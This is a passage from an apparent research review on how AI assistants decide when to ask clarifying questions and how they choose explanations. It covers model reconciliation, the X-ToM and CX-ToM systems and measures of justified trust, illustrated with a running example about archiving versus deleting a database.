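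In *Clarify or Answer*, Cao, Wen and Wang (2026) train one model to decide whether to ask and another to decide what to ask. The user's questions are about photographs, such as whether one was taken in the first or second half of the year, which depends on the hemisphere. Part of the reward is 0.5 if the user's reply changes the final answer and −0.3 if it doesn't. This reward is closer to the value of information, though it also favors questions whose replies make the answer worse. The model that decides whether to ask learns only whether context is missing, so it would treat the live database and the test data alike.

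Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, reward the outcome itself. They hide a set $\mathcal{H}$ of details from a full description of an image and let the model question a simulated user who knows them. The model then writes its own description $y$, and its reward is the share of the hidden details that $y$ contains:

$$r = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|} \sum_{i \in \mathcal{H}} \chi_i(y)$$

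Here $\chi_i(y)$ is 1 if detail $i$ is in the description and 0 if not. With one question per hidden detail, training raised the share of hidden details recovered from 27.7% to 78.2%. Without questions, the original and trained models each recovered about 14%, so the trained model had learned to ask and not just to guess.

The improvement also held with people. In a preregistered study, 76 participants each tried to recreate six pictures by describing them and answering questions for as long as they liked. They answered an average of 2.81 questions per picture with the trained model and 4.90 with the original, and the trained model's questions improved the match about twice as much. Its questions were about 21 words longer, so people read and wrote more in total, but they finished sooner.

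The model was less good at deciding when to stop asking questions. In tests with simulated users where it could choose when to stop, it usually asked too few questions and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points fewer details. During training it had always asked until the questions or the user's patience ran out, so it never practised stopping. In the study with people, the participants decided when to stop. The experiment is good evidence that a model can learn what to ask, but the model never had to choose between asking and acting.

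### Simulated users and real ones

Apart from that study, all these results come from users played by language models, and simulated users are easier to work with than real ones. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 simulators bring the same 165 customer-service problems to the same agent. The simulators tended to volunteer details early and stay polite when things went wrong. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulators.

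Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that the choice of simulator could also change an agent's success rate, by up to 9 percentage points. They compared the simulators with real users in four countries and found them least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues checked their simulator by having nine people read finished conversations and say whether the last answer would have satisfied them. They agreed with the simulator in 72 of 89 cases but with only 8 of its 18 rejections, so real users might let more answers pass without a correction. REVOIR also still performed well when a simulated user brushed off a fifth of its questions with replies like "Just go with your best guess," but no real person talked to it live.

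Acting first depends on the user correcting mistakes, which people do much less reliably than simulators. When Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the operator, 43% of their replies to a wrong plan left out the fact that would have fixed it, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated operator. In the database example, archiving first is better than asking a question with a penalty of 1 only if at least 72% of the users who want the records deleted say so. At the study's rate of 57%, acting first would be worth about 3.7 and asking 4.0, so the agent should ask instead. But "I wanted it deleted" is probably easier to volunteer than a fact about a delivery schedule, so the true rate for these users could well be higher.

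Questions may also make people less likely to catch mistakes. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people advice on everyday decisions such as buying a smart lock. Two of the three responses each person saw broke a stated requirement, for example by proposing installation in two weeks when the deadline was one week. Half the participants first answered two questions about their preferences. They then spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing each response and accepted 52% of the flawed ones unchanged. The other participants spent an average of 81 seconds and accepted 39%.

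Some of this is reasonable, since the responses followed the preferences people had just given, and people also accepted more of the correct responses. But they accepted flawed responses more often when the mistake was in a part of the decision they had answered a question about (60%) than when it was elsewhere (43%). The term $c$ in the calculation accounts for the user's time and effort, but not for this loss of attention. A user who has just answered a question about the records may be less likely to notice that the assistant archived the wrong database.

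## Choosing which facts to explain

Whether it asks first or acts first, the assistant will sometimes choose something other than what the user requested. If a user asks it to delete records and it proposes archiving them instead, the user will probably want to know why. The assistant needs to find the facts that would make archiving look sensible to this particular user, because most of what it knows about the storage system wouldn't help.

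### Explanations depend on what the listener believes

Shvo and colleagues, who described the three housemates and the wet floor, define an explanation by what it does to the listener's beliefs. Let $[\alpha]_i\varphi$ mean that $\varphi$ is true once person $i$ has revised their beliefs to take in $\alpha$. Then $\alpha$ explains $\beta$ to person $i$ if:

$$[\alpha]_i\,(B_i\beta \wedge \neg B_i\bot)$$

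The symbol $\bot$ stands for a contradiction. After taking in the explanation, the person must believe $\beta$ and still have consistent beliefs. For the database user, $\beta$ is "archiving is better than deleting", and "there is no backup" explains it.

An older logical definition requires an explanation to be consistent with what the listener already believes. That would rule out telling this user there is no backup, because the user believes there is one. Shvo and colleagues use belief revision, which lets the listener give up an old belief.

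Listeners also infer a good deal that an explanation doesn't state. In an example from *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025), Alice explains her tan to Bob by saying that she was just in Rome. Suppose she would tan if she was in Rome and it was sunny there, or if something else, such as a salon, tanned her. Bob can see the tan, which leaves five possible combinations of Rome, sun and salon. Being in Rome is a cause of the tan in only two of them, and it was sunny in both, so Bob learns that it was sunny even though Alice didn't mention the weather. If he already knew that it had rained in Rome all week, neither combination would be possible and the explanation would fail.

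An explainer who misjudges what the listener knows can say too much, say the wrong thing, or say nothing. If Mary forgets that Bob knows about the hole in the roof, she tells him about both the hole and the rain, which wastes a little of his time. If she confuses him with Tom, she mentions only the hole, and he still doesn't know why the floor is wet. If she thinks he already knows that the floor is wet, she doesn't explain anything. For the database assistant, explaining nothing would be the worst of these mistakes.

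### Model reconciliation

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) turned this idea into a procedure for agents that make plans. In model reconciliation, an agent explains its plan by correcting whichever of the user's beliefs about the task make the plan look wrong.

A model $M$ of a task contains the starting situation, the goal, and the available actions with their requirements, effects and costs. $C(\pi, M)$ is the cost of plan $\pi$ according to that model, and it is infinite if the plan wouldn't reach the goal. $C^*(M)$ is the cost of the cheapest plan that would. The agent's plan is optimal in its own model, $M_A$, but not in the user's model, $M_U$:

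$$C(\pi, M_A) = C^*(M_A), \qquad C(\pi, M_U) > C^*(M_U)$$

An explanation is a set of changes that turns $M_U$ into an updated model $\hat M$. It is complete if the agent's plan is now optimal for the user too:

$$C(\pi, \hat M) = C^*(\hat M)$$

Each change must bring the user's model closer to the agent's. The agent can therefore leave facts out, but it can't assert anything that it believes to be false. (Without that rule, the same search could look for persuasive falsehoods.)

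Suppose the user wants to keep the records but is wrong about three facts. They believe there is a backup when there is none, they think archiving takes one hour when it takes six, and they know the cheap storage tier by its old name. As in the earlier table, deletion is worth 2 to a user who believes there is a backup and −3 to one who knows there is none, and archiving is worth 1. Suppose also that the longer wait lowers the value of archiving to 0.5.

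| What the assistant tells the user | Delete | Archive | Which looks better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 1 | Delete |
| The tier has a new name | 2 | 1 | Delete |
| Archiving takes six hours | 2 | 0.5 | Delete |
| There is no backup | −3 | 1 | Archive |
| All three facts | −3 | 0.5 | Archive |

One fact is enough. The other two are true but aren't reasons to archive, though the user may want to hear about the six hours at some point.

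### Four kinds of explanation

Chakraborti and colleagues distinguish four kinds of explanation by how much they include.

| Kind | What it includes | In the database example | Does the plan look optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model patch | Every difference between the models | Backup, duration, name | Yes |
| Plan patch | Differences about the actions in the plan | Duration, name | Not necessarily |
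| Minimally complete | The fewest facts that make the plan optimal | Backup | Yes, but a later fact can undo it |
| Minimally monotonic | The fewest facts that keep it optimal whatever other differences the user learns of | Backup | Yes, and it stays that way |

The plan patch covers only archiving, so the assistant would give two facts and leave out the one that matters, the fact about the backup. That fact alone is a complete explanation. It is also monotonic, because archiving remains better than deletion whichever of the other facts the user hears later.

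That isn't always so. Chakraborti and colleagues describe a robot that may topple over unless it tucks in its arm and lowers its torso before driving. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso, so the robot plans to tuck and then drive. The user thinks the robot could just drive. Telling the user that driving requires a tucked arm is enough to make the plan look optimal. But if the user later learns that driving also requires a lowered torso, the plan will seem to be missing a step, because the user doesn't know that tucking the arm lowers the torso. A minimally monotonic explanation prevents this by stating that driving requires a lowered torso and that tucking the arm lowers it.

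### Searching for the shortest explanation

To find a minimally complete explanation, the agent starts from the user's model and searches through possible corrections:

1. It checks whether its plan is already optimal in the user's model. If so, there is nothing to explain.
2. It tries each single correction, then each pair, and so on. At each size it begins with corrections to actions that appear in its own plan or in the plan the user would expect.
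3. After each correction, it works out the best plan in the updated model, and it stops when its own plan is as good.

To find a minimally monotonic explanation, the agent instead starts from its own model and adds the user's mistakes back in. It looks for the largest set of mistakes it can leave uncorrected without ever making another plan look better, and must explain the rest. If a set of mistakes makes another plan look better, the agent can skip every larger set containing it. This cut the search from 1,024 models to between 32 and 128 in four block-stacking problems.

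In another set of block-stacking problems, Chakraborti and colleagues removed ten facts from the simulated user's model. Minimally complete explanations needed only two or three of the ten, and monotonic explanations needed three to five. The reduction was smaller in a delivery task with five differences, where both kinds of explanation needed four or five.

The search is slow because step 3 solves a whole planning problem every time. On one problem, it took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten. Chakraborti and colleagues tried a shortcut that replaces the full check with simpler tests, such as whether every action in the plan contributes something. The shortcut removes the guarantee, and in two delivery problems it returned three facts when five were needed.

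### Do people explain and understand plans this way?

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested the method on a mock search-and-rescue mission in a follow-up also called *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. A robot inside a damaged building knows which corridors rubble has blocked, while the commander outside has an old map.

In one experiment, 22 people played the robot and explained 12 routes by marking corrections on the commander's map. The 12 people who could mark as much as they liked mostly marked every difference. The other ten were told to use as little information as they could, and most of their explanations were minimally complete. Participants were more confident that map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient, and many added written comments, some of which compared the route with alternatives.

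In another experiment, 27 people played the commander. They judged whether each route was the best one or only workable, earning 50 points for a correct answer and losing 20 for a wrong one. They could give up 5 points for an explanation or skip the map. After an explanation, a large majority judged correctly. This is less impressive for complete explanations, because the route was always the best one in those cases, so anyone who simply trusted the robot would have answered correctly. But people also did well on maps where a plan patch could show only that the route was workable. The experiment had too few participants to show whether short explanations work better than full ones.

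The robot could also avoid explaining by taking the route that the commander expected. Its own best routes averaged a plan cost of 5.5 and 2.5 corrections. Compromise routes had a plan cost of 8.5 and needed one correction, and routes that needed none had a plan cost of 16. The database assistant can't avoid explaining this way, because the plan that needs no explanation is to delete the records.

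### When the agent is the one who is wrong

All of this work assumes that the agent's model is correct. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025) drops that assumption, arguing that neither the person nor the robot is likely to start with a complete picture of the task. Either can start a conversation about a mismatch, and a language model interprets what they say so that both pictures can change. The paper proposes an experiment with people but has no results from one.

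Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, built a two-way system for a robot arm on a wheelchair. Suppose the user asks why the robot can't grasp the "greenish cup". A language model picks out the action and the object, then goes through the robot's records:

1. Does the robot know this kind of object at all?
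2. Can it in fact perform the action right now?
3. Has it located such an object in the room?
4. Is some unmet requirement blocking the action, or has the robot never learned it?

The robot explains the first mismatch it finds, for example that it hasn't located a green mug. If the user disagrees, the robot may suggest moving the wheelchair for a better view, or it may add the mug to its records.

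Besch and colleagues ran 40 recorded situations three times each. The system was right every time it explained that an object was missing from the robot's records, and 79% of the time it explained an unmet requirement. Some errors came from names in the robot's records, such as a kitchen cabinet listed under its product name, "ikea_bagganas", which the language model sometimes misidentified as an IKEA bag. A short dictionary of such names raised accuracy from 79% to 92%. The same language model did considerably worse with only the camera image. There has been no user study yet.

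In the simplest cases, the robot overwrites its record with whatever the user tells it. This is reasonable when the user can see that the drawer is closed. But if the database user replied "There is a backup, I'm sure of it," an assistant that accepted the correction would then delete the only copy. The assistant should search again or ask where the backup is.

If the user turns out to want the records gone, the formal method treats that difference in goals as another thing to correct in the user's model. That makes sense when a robot is explaining its own assignment, but here the user chooses the goal, so the assistant should change its plan.

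An agent and its user may not need to agree on everything. *The Theory of Mind Utility* (2026), a formal account of how agents infer each other's mental states, treats partial agreement as the expected result when both sides reconcile their views, which is consistent with earlier research on human conversation.

### When the agent doesn't know the user's model

The search also needs a copy of the user's model to start from. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) surveys several methods for when the agent doesn't have one. The agent can keep a set of possible user models and look for an explanation that works for all of them. It can estimate the model from the alternative the user asks about. Or it can learn, without an explicit model, which facts make its actions look sensible to people.

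An explanation that works whichever mistake the user has made tends to be longer. If the assistant can't tell whether the user thinks there is a backup or has mistaken the live database for a test copy, it can say, "This is the live database, and it has no backup." Each user gets one fact they didn't need, which is a minor drawback. With ten possible misunderstandings, asking the user what they believe would be better.

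The agent can also attach probabilities to what the user believes. Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues (2024), in *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios*, start from a logical version of the method, where an explanation consists of facts to add, $\epsilon^+$, and beliefs to retract, $\epsilon^-$. Together they must make the conclusion $\varphi$ follow from the user's beliefs $K_U$:

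$$(K_U \cup \epsilon^+) \setminus \epsilon^- \models \varphi$$

For the database user, $\epsilon^+$ is "no backup exists" and $\epsilon^-$ is "a backup exists". In the probabilistic version, the agent looks for facts that make the conclusion more probable to the user and conflict as little as possible with what the user probably believes. The researchers tested this on benchmark problems, not on people.

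An agent that starts with the right model of a user's beliefs can still end up with a wrong one, because people don't change only the beliefs they are told to change. In *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?*, Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2025) gave people a general rule and a fact, for example that worried people find it difficult to concentrate and that a certain person was worried. They then added that this person had no trouble concentrating. Of the explanations that 62 participants gave, 83% changed the rule and 17% rejected the fact. When another 60 people received explanations from a source described as trustworthy, 86% of their revisions went beyond the fact. The study's design partly accounts for this result, since those explanations described exceptions to the rule.

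The third experiment is the most convincing because Vasileiou and colleagues counted the changes people made. They replaced the general rules with several specific statements, and 67% of the revisions by 60 new participants changed more statements than consistency required. In the simplest problems, where one change was enough, people made 2.14 on average.

A user who hears that one database has no backup may also stop believing that the company's other databases have backups. If the assistant then changes only one entry in its user model, its next explanation will assume beliefs the user no longer holds. *Human-Aware Belief Revision* (2024) proposes a framework in which the agent, guided by the explanation, revises its model of the user the way people seem to revise their beliefs.

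### When the user can't work out the rest

A complete explanation is supposed to make the agent's plan optimal in the user's model, but that helps only if the user can tell that the plan is optimal. The search-and-rescue commanders asked for an explanation about a third of the time even when the route was already the best one on their own map. They may have been cautious, but Chakraborti and colleagues also took the requests as a sign that routes were hard to check.

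One remedy is to explain a simplified version of the task that includes only the detail the user's question requires. In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) compare this to how a physician explains a diagnosis differently to a patient and to a colleague.

Another option is to spread the facts out over time. In *Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming* (Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues, 2019), the agent compares its plan with the one the user expects and explains only the next difference, just before reaching it. The database assistant could mention the missing backup when it proposes to archive and the six hours when it starts.

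In their experiment, people supervised a simulated Mars rover while also solving puzzles, and flagged any of its 30 actions that seemed questionable. The researchers had planted two random actions among the 30.

| When participants got the explanation | Accuracy | Actions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All at the start | 80% | 7.3 |
| In pieces, at arbitrary times | 75% | 8.8 |
| In pieces, when needed (three versions) | 85–87% | 4.9–5.3 |

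Splitting up the explanation helped only when each piece came at the right moment. The researchers recruited 150 people but dropped everyone who missed the planted actions, leaving 94, so the results come from people who were paying attention. An overloaded user might miss a late explanation.

Sometimes no plan will do what the user wants, and the agent has to explain that instead. In *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*, Sarwar (2025) extends reconciliation to this case for systems that combine discrete steps with continuously changing quantities, such as a water level. The method looks for a set of constraints that can't all hold, but could if any one were dropped. If the user wanted the space freed within an hour, every record kept and no money spent, the assistant could point out that these three demands conflict and let the user decide which to give up.

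### Equally short explanations can differ in value

More than one explanation can also be minimal. Suppose a company rule blocks all deletions until Monday. "Deletions are blocked until Monday" and "there is no backup" are each a single fact that would make archiving the better choice today. But a user who hears only about the rule will come back on Monday and delete the records, still believing there is a backup. The search can avoid this if the designer gives each correction its own weight, as Chakraborti and colleagues suggested in 2017, so that leaving out a dangerous mistake counts for more than leaving out a renamed tier. Somebody still has to choose the weights, and the 2020 survey cites a study in which people valued some corrections more than others that were equivalent in theory.

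Shorter explanations are not always better, either. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of findings from the social sciences, describes an experiment about a woman with weight gain, fatigue and nausea. People preferred one cause that explained all three symptoms, pregnancy, to three separate causes. Pregnancy was the shorter explanation, but it also explained more than any of the separate causes did, whereas a fact that removes one objection to a plan may explain nothing else. *Explainable agency* (2024) reviews evidence that people favour simple explanations more for physical systems than for social ones, and concludes that neither simple nor complex explanations are always preferred. Harding and colleagues drop the requirement that an explanation contain nothing superfluous. "There is no backup, because someone switched off the nightly job in March" contains more than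 the database user needs to choose archiving, but they also learn from it what to fix.

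## Learning to explain over the course of a dialogue

Model reconciliation searches for an explanation, starting from a model of the user's beliefs. An agent can also learn from many conversations what to explain next, and update its estimate of what the user has understood during each one. Akula and colleagues' X-ToM (2019) learned to do this by playing a game with users.

### The blurred-image game

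The user sees a blurred photograph and has to work out, for example, whether the person in it is running or walking. X-ToM has the sharp version and a computer vision program's interpretation of it, which is a graph of body parts, poses and the relations between them. Each turn has four steps:

1. The user picks a question from a list, such as "Where is the left arm?"
2. X-ToM updates its estimate of what the user has recognised so far.
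3. It reveals a "bubble", a round patch of the photograph that becomes sharper and shows evidence the program used to answer the question.
4. The user tries to solve the task, and rates their confidence and how helpful the bubbles were.

The estimate in step 2 is the one labelled UinM in the first section. It is a graph like the vision program's own, and it starts out empty. If $U_i$ is a candidate graph, $q_i$ the user's question, $h_i$ the bubbles so far and $T$ the task, then:

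$$P(U_i \mid h_i, q_i, T) \propto P(q_i \mid h_i, U_i, T)\,P(h_i \mid U_i, T)\,P(U_i, T)$$

The prior gives every graph the same probability. X-ToM estimates the two likelihoods from how often each question and each series of bubbles occurred in earlier games. It then keeps the most probable graph.

A bubble has four groups of parameters:

- **content**: how large and how sharp the patch is
- **act**: which kind of inference it illustrates, since the program can detect a part directly, infer it from smaller parts, or infer it from the larger part it belongs to
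- **attention**: which body part it is about
- **discourse**: how it relates to earlier bubbles, for example by adding detail or moving to a new part

A neural network chooses these parameters. Its input is the program's interpretation, the estimate of the user, the current question and the earlier bubbles. Akula and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning in games with about 2,400 online workers. The reward after $i$ bubbles was:

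$$r_i = \frac{1}{i}\exp\left(\frac{ss_i \cdot cf_i \cdot sf_i}{C_i}\right), \qquad C_i = \sum_{j=1}^{i}\frac{1}{b_j^{cnt}}$$

Here $ss_i$ is 1 if the user's answer is right and −1 if it is wrong, and $cf_i$ and $sf_i$ are the ratings of confidence and satisfaction, from 1 to 5. A confident wrong answer therefore earns less than a hesitant one. $C_i$ is the cost of the bubbles, and it depends on their content:

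$$b^{cnt} = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\log\big(4\pi^2\sigma_1^2\sigma_2^2\big)$$

The size of the bubble depends on $\sigma_1$ and its sharpness on $\sigma_2$.

For any given number of bubbles, the cost in Akula and colleagues' formula falls as the bubbles reveal more, although they write that a large cost means the bubbles revealed a lot. With the values they used, the smallest and blurriest bubble has a content of 2.98 and adds 0.34 to the cost, while the largest and sharpest has a content of 7.05 and adds only 0.14. So the formula penalises long dialogues, as intended, but when the user answers correctly it also favours revealing as much as possible each time.

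The printed formula conflicts with the reason they give for keeping bubbles small. A large bubble around the wrist also shows the elbow, so the user can't tell whether the program located the wrist exactly. Their description would fit a penalty that added up the content itself. If they trained X-ToM with the formula as printed, little besides the satisfaction rating discouraged oversized bubbles.

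### What the estimate of the user added

Akula and colleagues compared X-ToM with a version that was trained the same way but had no estimate of the user. They also compared it with bubbles that three graduate students had agreed were best.

| Who chose the bubbles | Test games | Tasks solved | Average bubbles | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ToM | 500 | 81.3% | 10.5 | 0.91 |
| X-ToM without the user estimate | 500 | 77.1% | 28 | 0.42 |
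| Graduate students | 100 | 78.9% | 6 | 0.62 |

Users solved about as many tasks with the estimate as without it, but the estimate cut the number of bubbles by more than 60%. The students' choices needed even fewer. X-ToM earned a higher reward than the students, which isn't very surprising, because it was trained to maximise that reward and they weren't.

The comparison isolates the effect of an explicit estimate of the user on how quickly blurred images are solved. X-ToM computes the estimate from the questions and earlier bubbles, which the network also receives directly. So the estimate probably helped by organising that evidence and adding statistics from other people's games, not by adding anything new about this user. Akula and colleagues did not run their trust test on the version without the estimate, so the comparison doesn't show whether the estimate affects trust.

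### Measuring justified trust

In the second phase of the game, the user predicts what the vision program will detect in new, sharp photographs, and the user's trust is justified to the extent that the predictions are right. Let $C$ be the photographs the program gets right and $W$ the ones it gets wrong. Let $P_+$ be those where the user expects it to succeed, and $P_-$ those where the user expects it to fail. Justified positive trust (JPT), justified negative trust (JNT) and reliance (Rc) are then:

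$$JPT = \frac{|P_+ \cap C|}{|C|}, \qquad JNT = \frac{|P_- \cap W|}{|W|}, \qquad Rc = \frac{|P_+ \cap C| + |P_- \cap W|}{|C| + |W|}$$

This is the simple version. In X-ToM, the researchers count body parts in the graphs instead of whole photographs. They count separately for each kind of inference and average over games.

Suppose the program finds the left arm in eight photographs out of ten, and three users predict how it will do.

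| User | Predictions | JPT | JNT | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | Success on all ten | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Cautious | Success on six of the eight, failure on the other four | 75% | 100% | 80% |
| Well informed | All ten correct | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The trusting user knows only that the program is usually right, and would accept both of its errors. The cautious user would catch both errors and waste some time double-checking two correct results. Reliance can't distinguish these two people, because it counts every photograph equally and successes are more common. (Akula and colleagues describe reliance as proportional to the sum of JPT and JNT, but that holds only when the program succeeds and fails equally often. Here the sums are 100% and 175%.)

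Measuring negative trust separately gives failures the same weight as successes, even when failures are rare. This is sensible because the user's own judgement can change the outcome when the assistant fails. Suppose the database assistant skips offline drives when it searches for backups. A user who simply considers the assistant reliable will accept that no backup exists, but one who knows about the skipped drives will check them first.

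Akula and colleagues measured trust in 120 people from a university's psychology pool, none of whom had a background in computer vision. One group saw only the program's answers. Another also saw saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influenced an answer. A third group, which used X-ToM, scored significantly higher than the others on justified positive trust (JPT), justified negative trust (JNT) and reliance.

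Saliency maps did no better than answers without an explanation, and people who saw them felt less able to rely on the program. A saliency map shows which pixels mattered but not how the program used them to reach its answer. In one photograph of a person walking, the three most influential regions were all on the right arm. X-ToM chose the left arm, the right arm and the lower body, which together make walking much easier to recognise.

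The X-ToM group had an advantage, though, because the test covered the three kinds of inference, which the bubbles illustrate and saliency maps don't. The study also had no group that used X-ToM without its estimate of the user, so the effect of modelling the user can't be separated from the effect of a better kind of explanation. X-ToM's users found its explanations more useful, sufficient and detailed, but they weren't significantly more confident and didn't rate them as easier to understand.

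### Adding contrasts

A later system, CX-ToM (Akula, Wang and colleagues, 2021), makes that separation possible. It explains an image classifier's answers with counterfactuals, which describe what would have to be different for the classifier to give another answer. If the classifier labels an animal a goat, CX-ToM might explain that the label would have been "sheep" if the animal had wool and no beard or horns. The researchers call such an explanation a fault-line. Like a minimal explanation of a plan, it includes as few facts as possible.

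To find a fault-line, CX-ToM first groups the image regions that influence the classifier's output into concepts such as "wool" or "stripes". It then looks for a small set of concepts to add or remove that would change the classifier's prediction. It makes these changes to the classifier's internal activations, so it doesn't need to generate a realistic image of the altered object.

The explanation also depends on which alternative label it rules out. Suppose the classifier labels a picture "woman". A user who trusts it to recognise people but doubts that it can tell women from men needs the contrast with "man". A user who doubts that it can recognise people at all would learn more from the contrast with "deer". CX-ToM uses a learned policy to choose the contrast. The reward is positive if the user can then say which features the classifier relies on, and higher for shorter dialogues.

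In the main experiment, people studied 25 images with one kind of explanation or none. They then predicted how the classifier would label eight new images.

| What people saw while studying | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier's answers only | 21.4% | 28.1% |
| Saliency maps (Grad-CAM) | 29.2% | 39.1% |
| Best earlier method | 51.0% | 64.5% |
| Fault-lines with a random contrast | 69.1% | 70.5% |
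| Fault-lines with a contrast chosen by the policy | 72.1% | 74.5% |

Most of the improvement came from the fault-lines themselves. Choosing the contrast added 3 points for non-experts and 4 for experts. The groups were small, with 12 non-experts or five experts in each. If each image counted once, 3 points is about three of the 96 answers from a group of non-experts. With two other classifiers, the policy added between 1 and 4 points, in groups of four and two people. The researchers had also removed noisy concepts and fault-lines by hand, which an assistant in everyday use couldn't rely on someone to do.

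Akula and colleagues call these percentages justified trust, which they define as the sum of positive and negative justified trust. By that definition, someone who tossed a coin for each image would score about 100%, yet the paper lists random guessing at 6.6%. The percentages must therefore measure how often people named the label the classifier would give. That is still a good test of understanding, but it doesn't show whether people could anticipate the classifier's failures.

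The policy is also a fairly limited model of the user. It learned from 15 people. Its input records which image classes the dialogue has covered, not what the current user believes, so it may have learned mainly which contrasts help most people.

### When an explanation is worth giving

A teacher can also decide that the listener doesn't need an explanation. In Saha, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?*, a larger language model helps a smaller one answer questions, but it may explain only a limited share of them. From a few examples of the student's work, the teacher predicts how confident the student would be in the correct answer with its own reasoning, $\hat c_{pre}$, and with the teacher's explanation, $\hat c_{post}$. The expected utility of explaining is the difference:

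$$\hat U = \hat c_{post} - \hat c_{pre}$$

The teacher explains the questions with the highest $\hat U$. This resembles the value of information, except that the teacher gives the information and the listener's answer might change.

The student scored 58% alone on yes-or-no questions that require several steps of reasoning. When the teacher explained the 40% of questions where it expected to help most, the student scored 71%. When the teacher explained every question, the score dropped to 63%, because the teacher also made mistakes and was explaining questions that the student would have done better to answer alone. Choosing questions by the teacher's confidence didn't work, because that confidence doesn't show which questions the student finds hard.

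The teacher's predictions of the student were far from perfect. The student's accuracy peaked at 71% with these predictions, compared with 81% when the student reported its real confidence. The teacher also needed the correct answers to calculate $\hat U$. When it used its own answers instead, explaining a fifth of the questions raised the student's accuracy by only about 2 points, compared with up to 7 with the correct answers. A much stronger teacher using its own answers raised it by up to 5 points.

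Saha and colleagues then tried adapting the explanations to the student. They showed the teacher examples of explanations that had turned the student's wrong answers into right ones. With their largest teacher, this added 2.4 points, which wasn't statistically significant. Choosing when to explain had clearly helped, but the evidence for adapting how to explain was much weaker. The explanations had some lasting value, since the student scored 61.6% on new questions after seeing ten explained examples, compared with 59% after examples without explanations.

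How much a teacher gains by adapting also depends on how much it has seen of the learner, as Grislain and colleagues found with their artificial teachers. Each simulated learner has a goal $g$ (a door of a certain colour, which needs a matching key) and a field of view $v$. The teacher watches it in one small room, then picks a demonstration $d$ for a building with nine rooms. If $b(g,v)$ is the teacher's belief about the learner, the expected utility of the demonstration is:

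$$\hat u(d) = \sum_{g,v} b(g,v)\,\hat R(g, v \mid d) - c(d)$$

$\hat R$ is the reward the learner should earn after the demonstration, and the cost $c(d)$ rises with the demonstration's length. Showing every key and door would help every learner, but it would take too long.

A teacher that could watch the learner for a whole episode and knew exactly how learners choose their moves gave demonstrations about as useful as those of a teacher that already knew the learner's goal and field of view. With short-sighted learners, teachers that didn't adapt did at most half as well. Learners who could see the whole building succeeded after any demonstration, so adapting to them mattered much less.

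The result reversed when the teacher saw only ten moves and had just a rough model that treated learners as almost perfectly efficient. This teacher misread the learners and did worse than one who gave everyone the demonstration that was best on average. An assistant that has seen one message from a new user may be in a similar position, so it might do better to start with an explanation that suits most people and adapt as it learns more.

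### Whether language models fit the explanation to the listener

A language model can adapt an explanation on request, but people often can't tell who it is for. In *ELI-Why*, Joshi, He and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 answer "why" questions for readers with an elementary, high-school or graduate education. Raters who didn't know the intended level identified it about 50% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing and 79% for explanations the researchers had picked from websites. In another experiment, people judged explanations meant for their own level and found GPT-4's about 20% less informative than the ones from websites.

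They tested a 2023 version of GPT-4, but *Mind the Prompt* (2026) found a similar result. People matched 49.8% of explanations of a construction plan to the right type of reader, although adapted explanations tended to make people feel they understood better. A person's level of education is also closer to a profile than to a model of their beliefs. Two graduates can have different misconceptions, and using longer words wouldn't help either of them much.

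A conversation can give a language model more information about what the user understands, if the model uses it. In *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues* (Fichtel, Spliethöver and colleagues, 2025), 277 people learned about black holes, sleep or the board game Quarto from Llama 3.1, an open model from 2024. For some of them, the model was prompted to keep checking what the person understood and to adjust its help. With this prompt, the model asked more questions, and people rated it as more collaborative, at 4.1 out of 5 compared with 3.7. But they did no better on a test of the topic, with 74.6% correct compared with 75.1%.

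Part of the problem was that the model responded inconsistently to signs of confusion. In the few conversations where someone signalled that they hadn't understood, a measure of reading difficulty showed that the model's next explanations became about 14% to 15% simpler for sleep and black holes, but 38% harder for Quarto. People who explained more of the topic back to the model tended to score slightly higher, which may mean that explaining helped them or that they already understood more.

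Newer models do well when the task spells out everything they need to know about the learner. Harootonian, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?*, showed models a map of points and connections, along with the route a learner had taken. The learner knew only some of the connections, and the model could reveal one more. The ideal teacher infers from the route which connections $T_L$ the learner knows, then reveals the connection $x$ that should improve the next route most:

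$$U(x) = \sum_{T_L} P(T_L \mid \text{route})\,\big(V(T_L \cup \{x\}) - V(T_L)\big)$$

$V$ is the most points the learner can earn with what it knows. This calculation predicted most models' choices better than rules of thumb such as revealing the connection to the most valuable points. One group of human teachers reasoned about the learner, and the other relied on rules of thumb.

Harootonian and colleagues also asked the models to mark three connections the learner probably didn't know before choosing one to reveal. The same exercise had improved people's teaching, even after they stopped doing it. The models marked sensible connections, but their later teaching didn't reliably improve and sometimes got worse. Most were already teaching close to the ideal, so they may have had little room to improve.

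### Training a model to teach

*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a survey, describes tutoring as the same loop that X-ToM follows, in which the tutor estimates what the learner knows, chooses what to do, and treats the learner's response as new evidence. It also notes that a model trained to be correct will usually give away the full answer.

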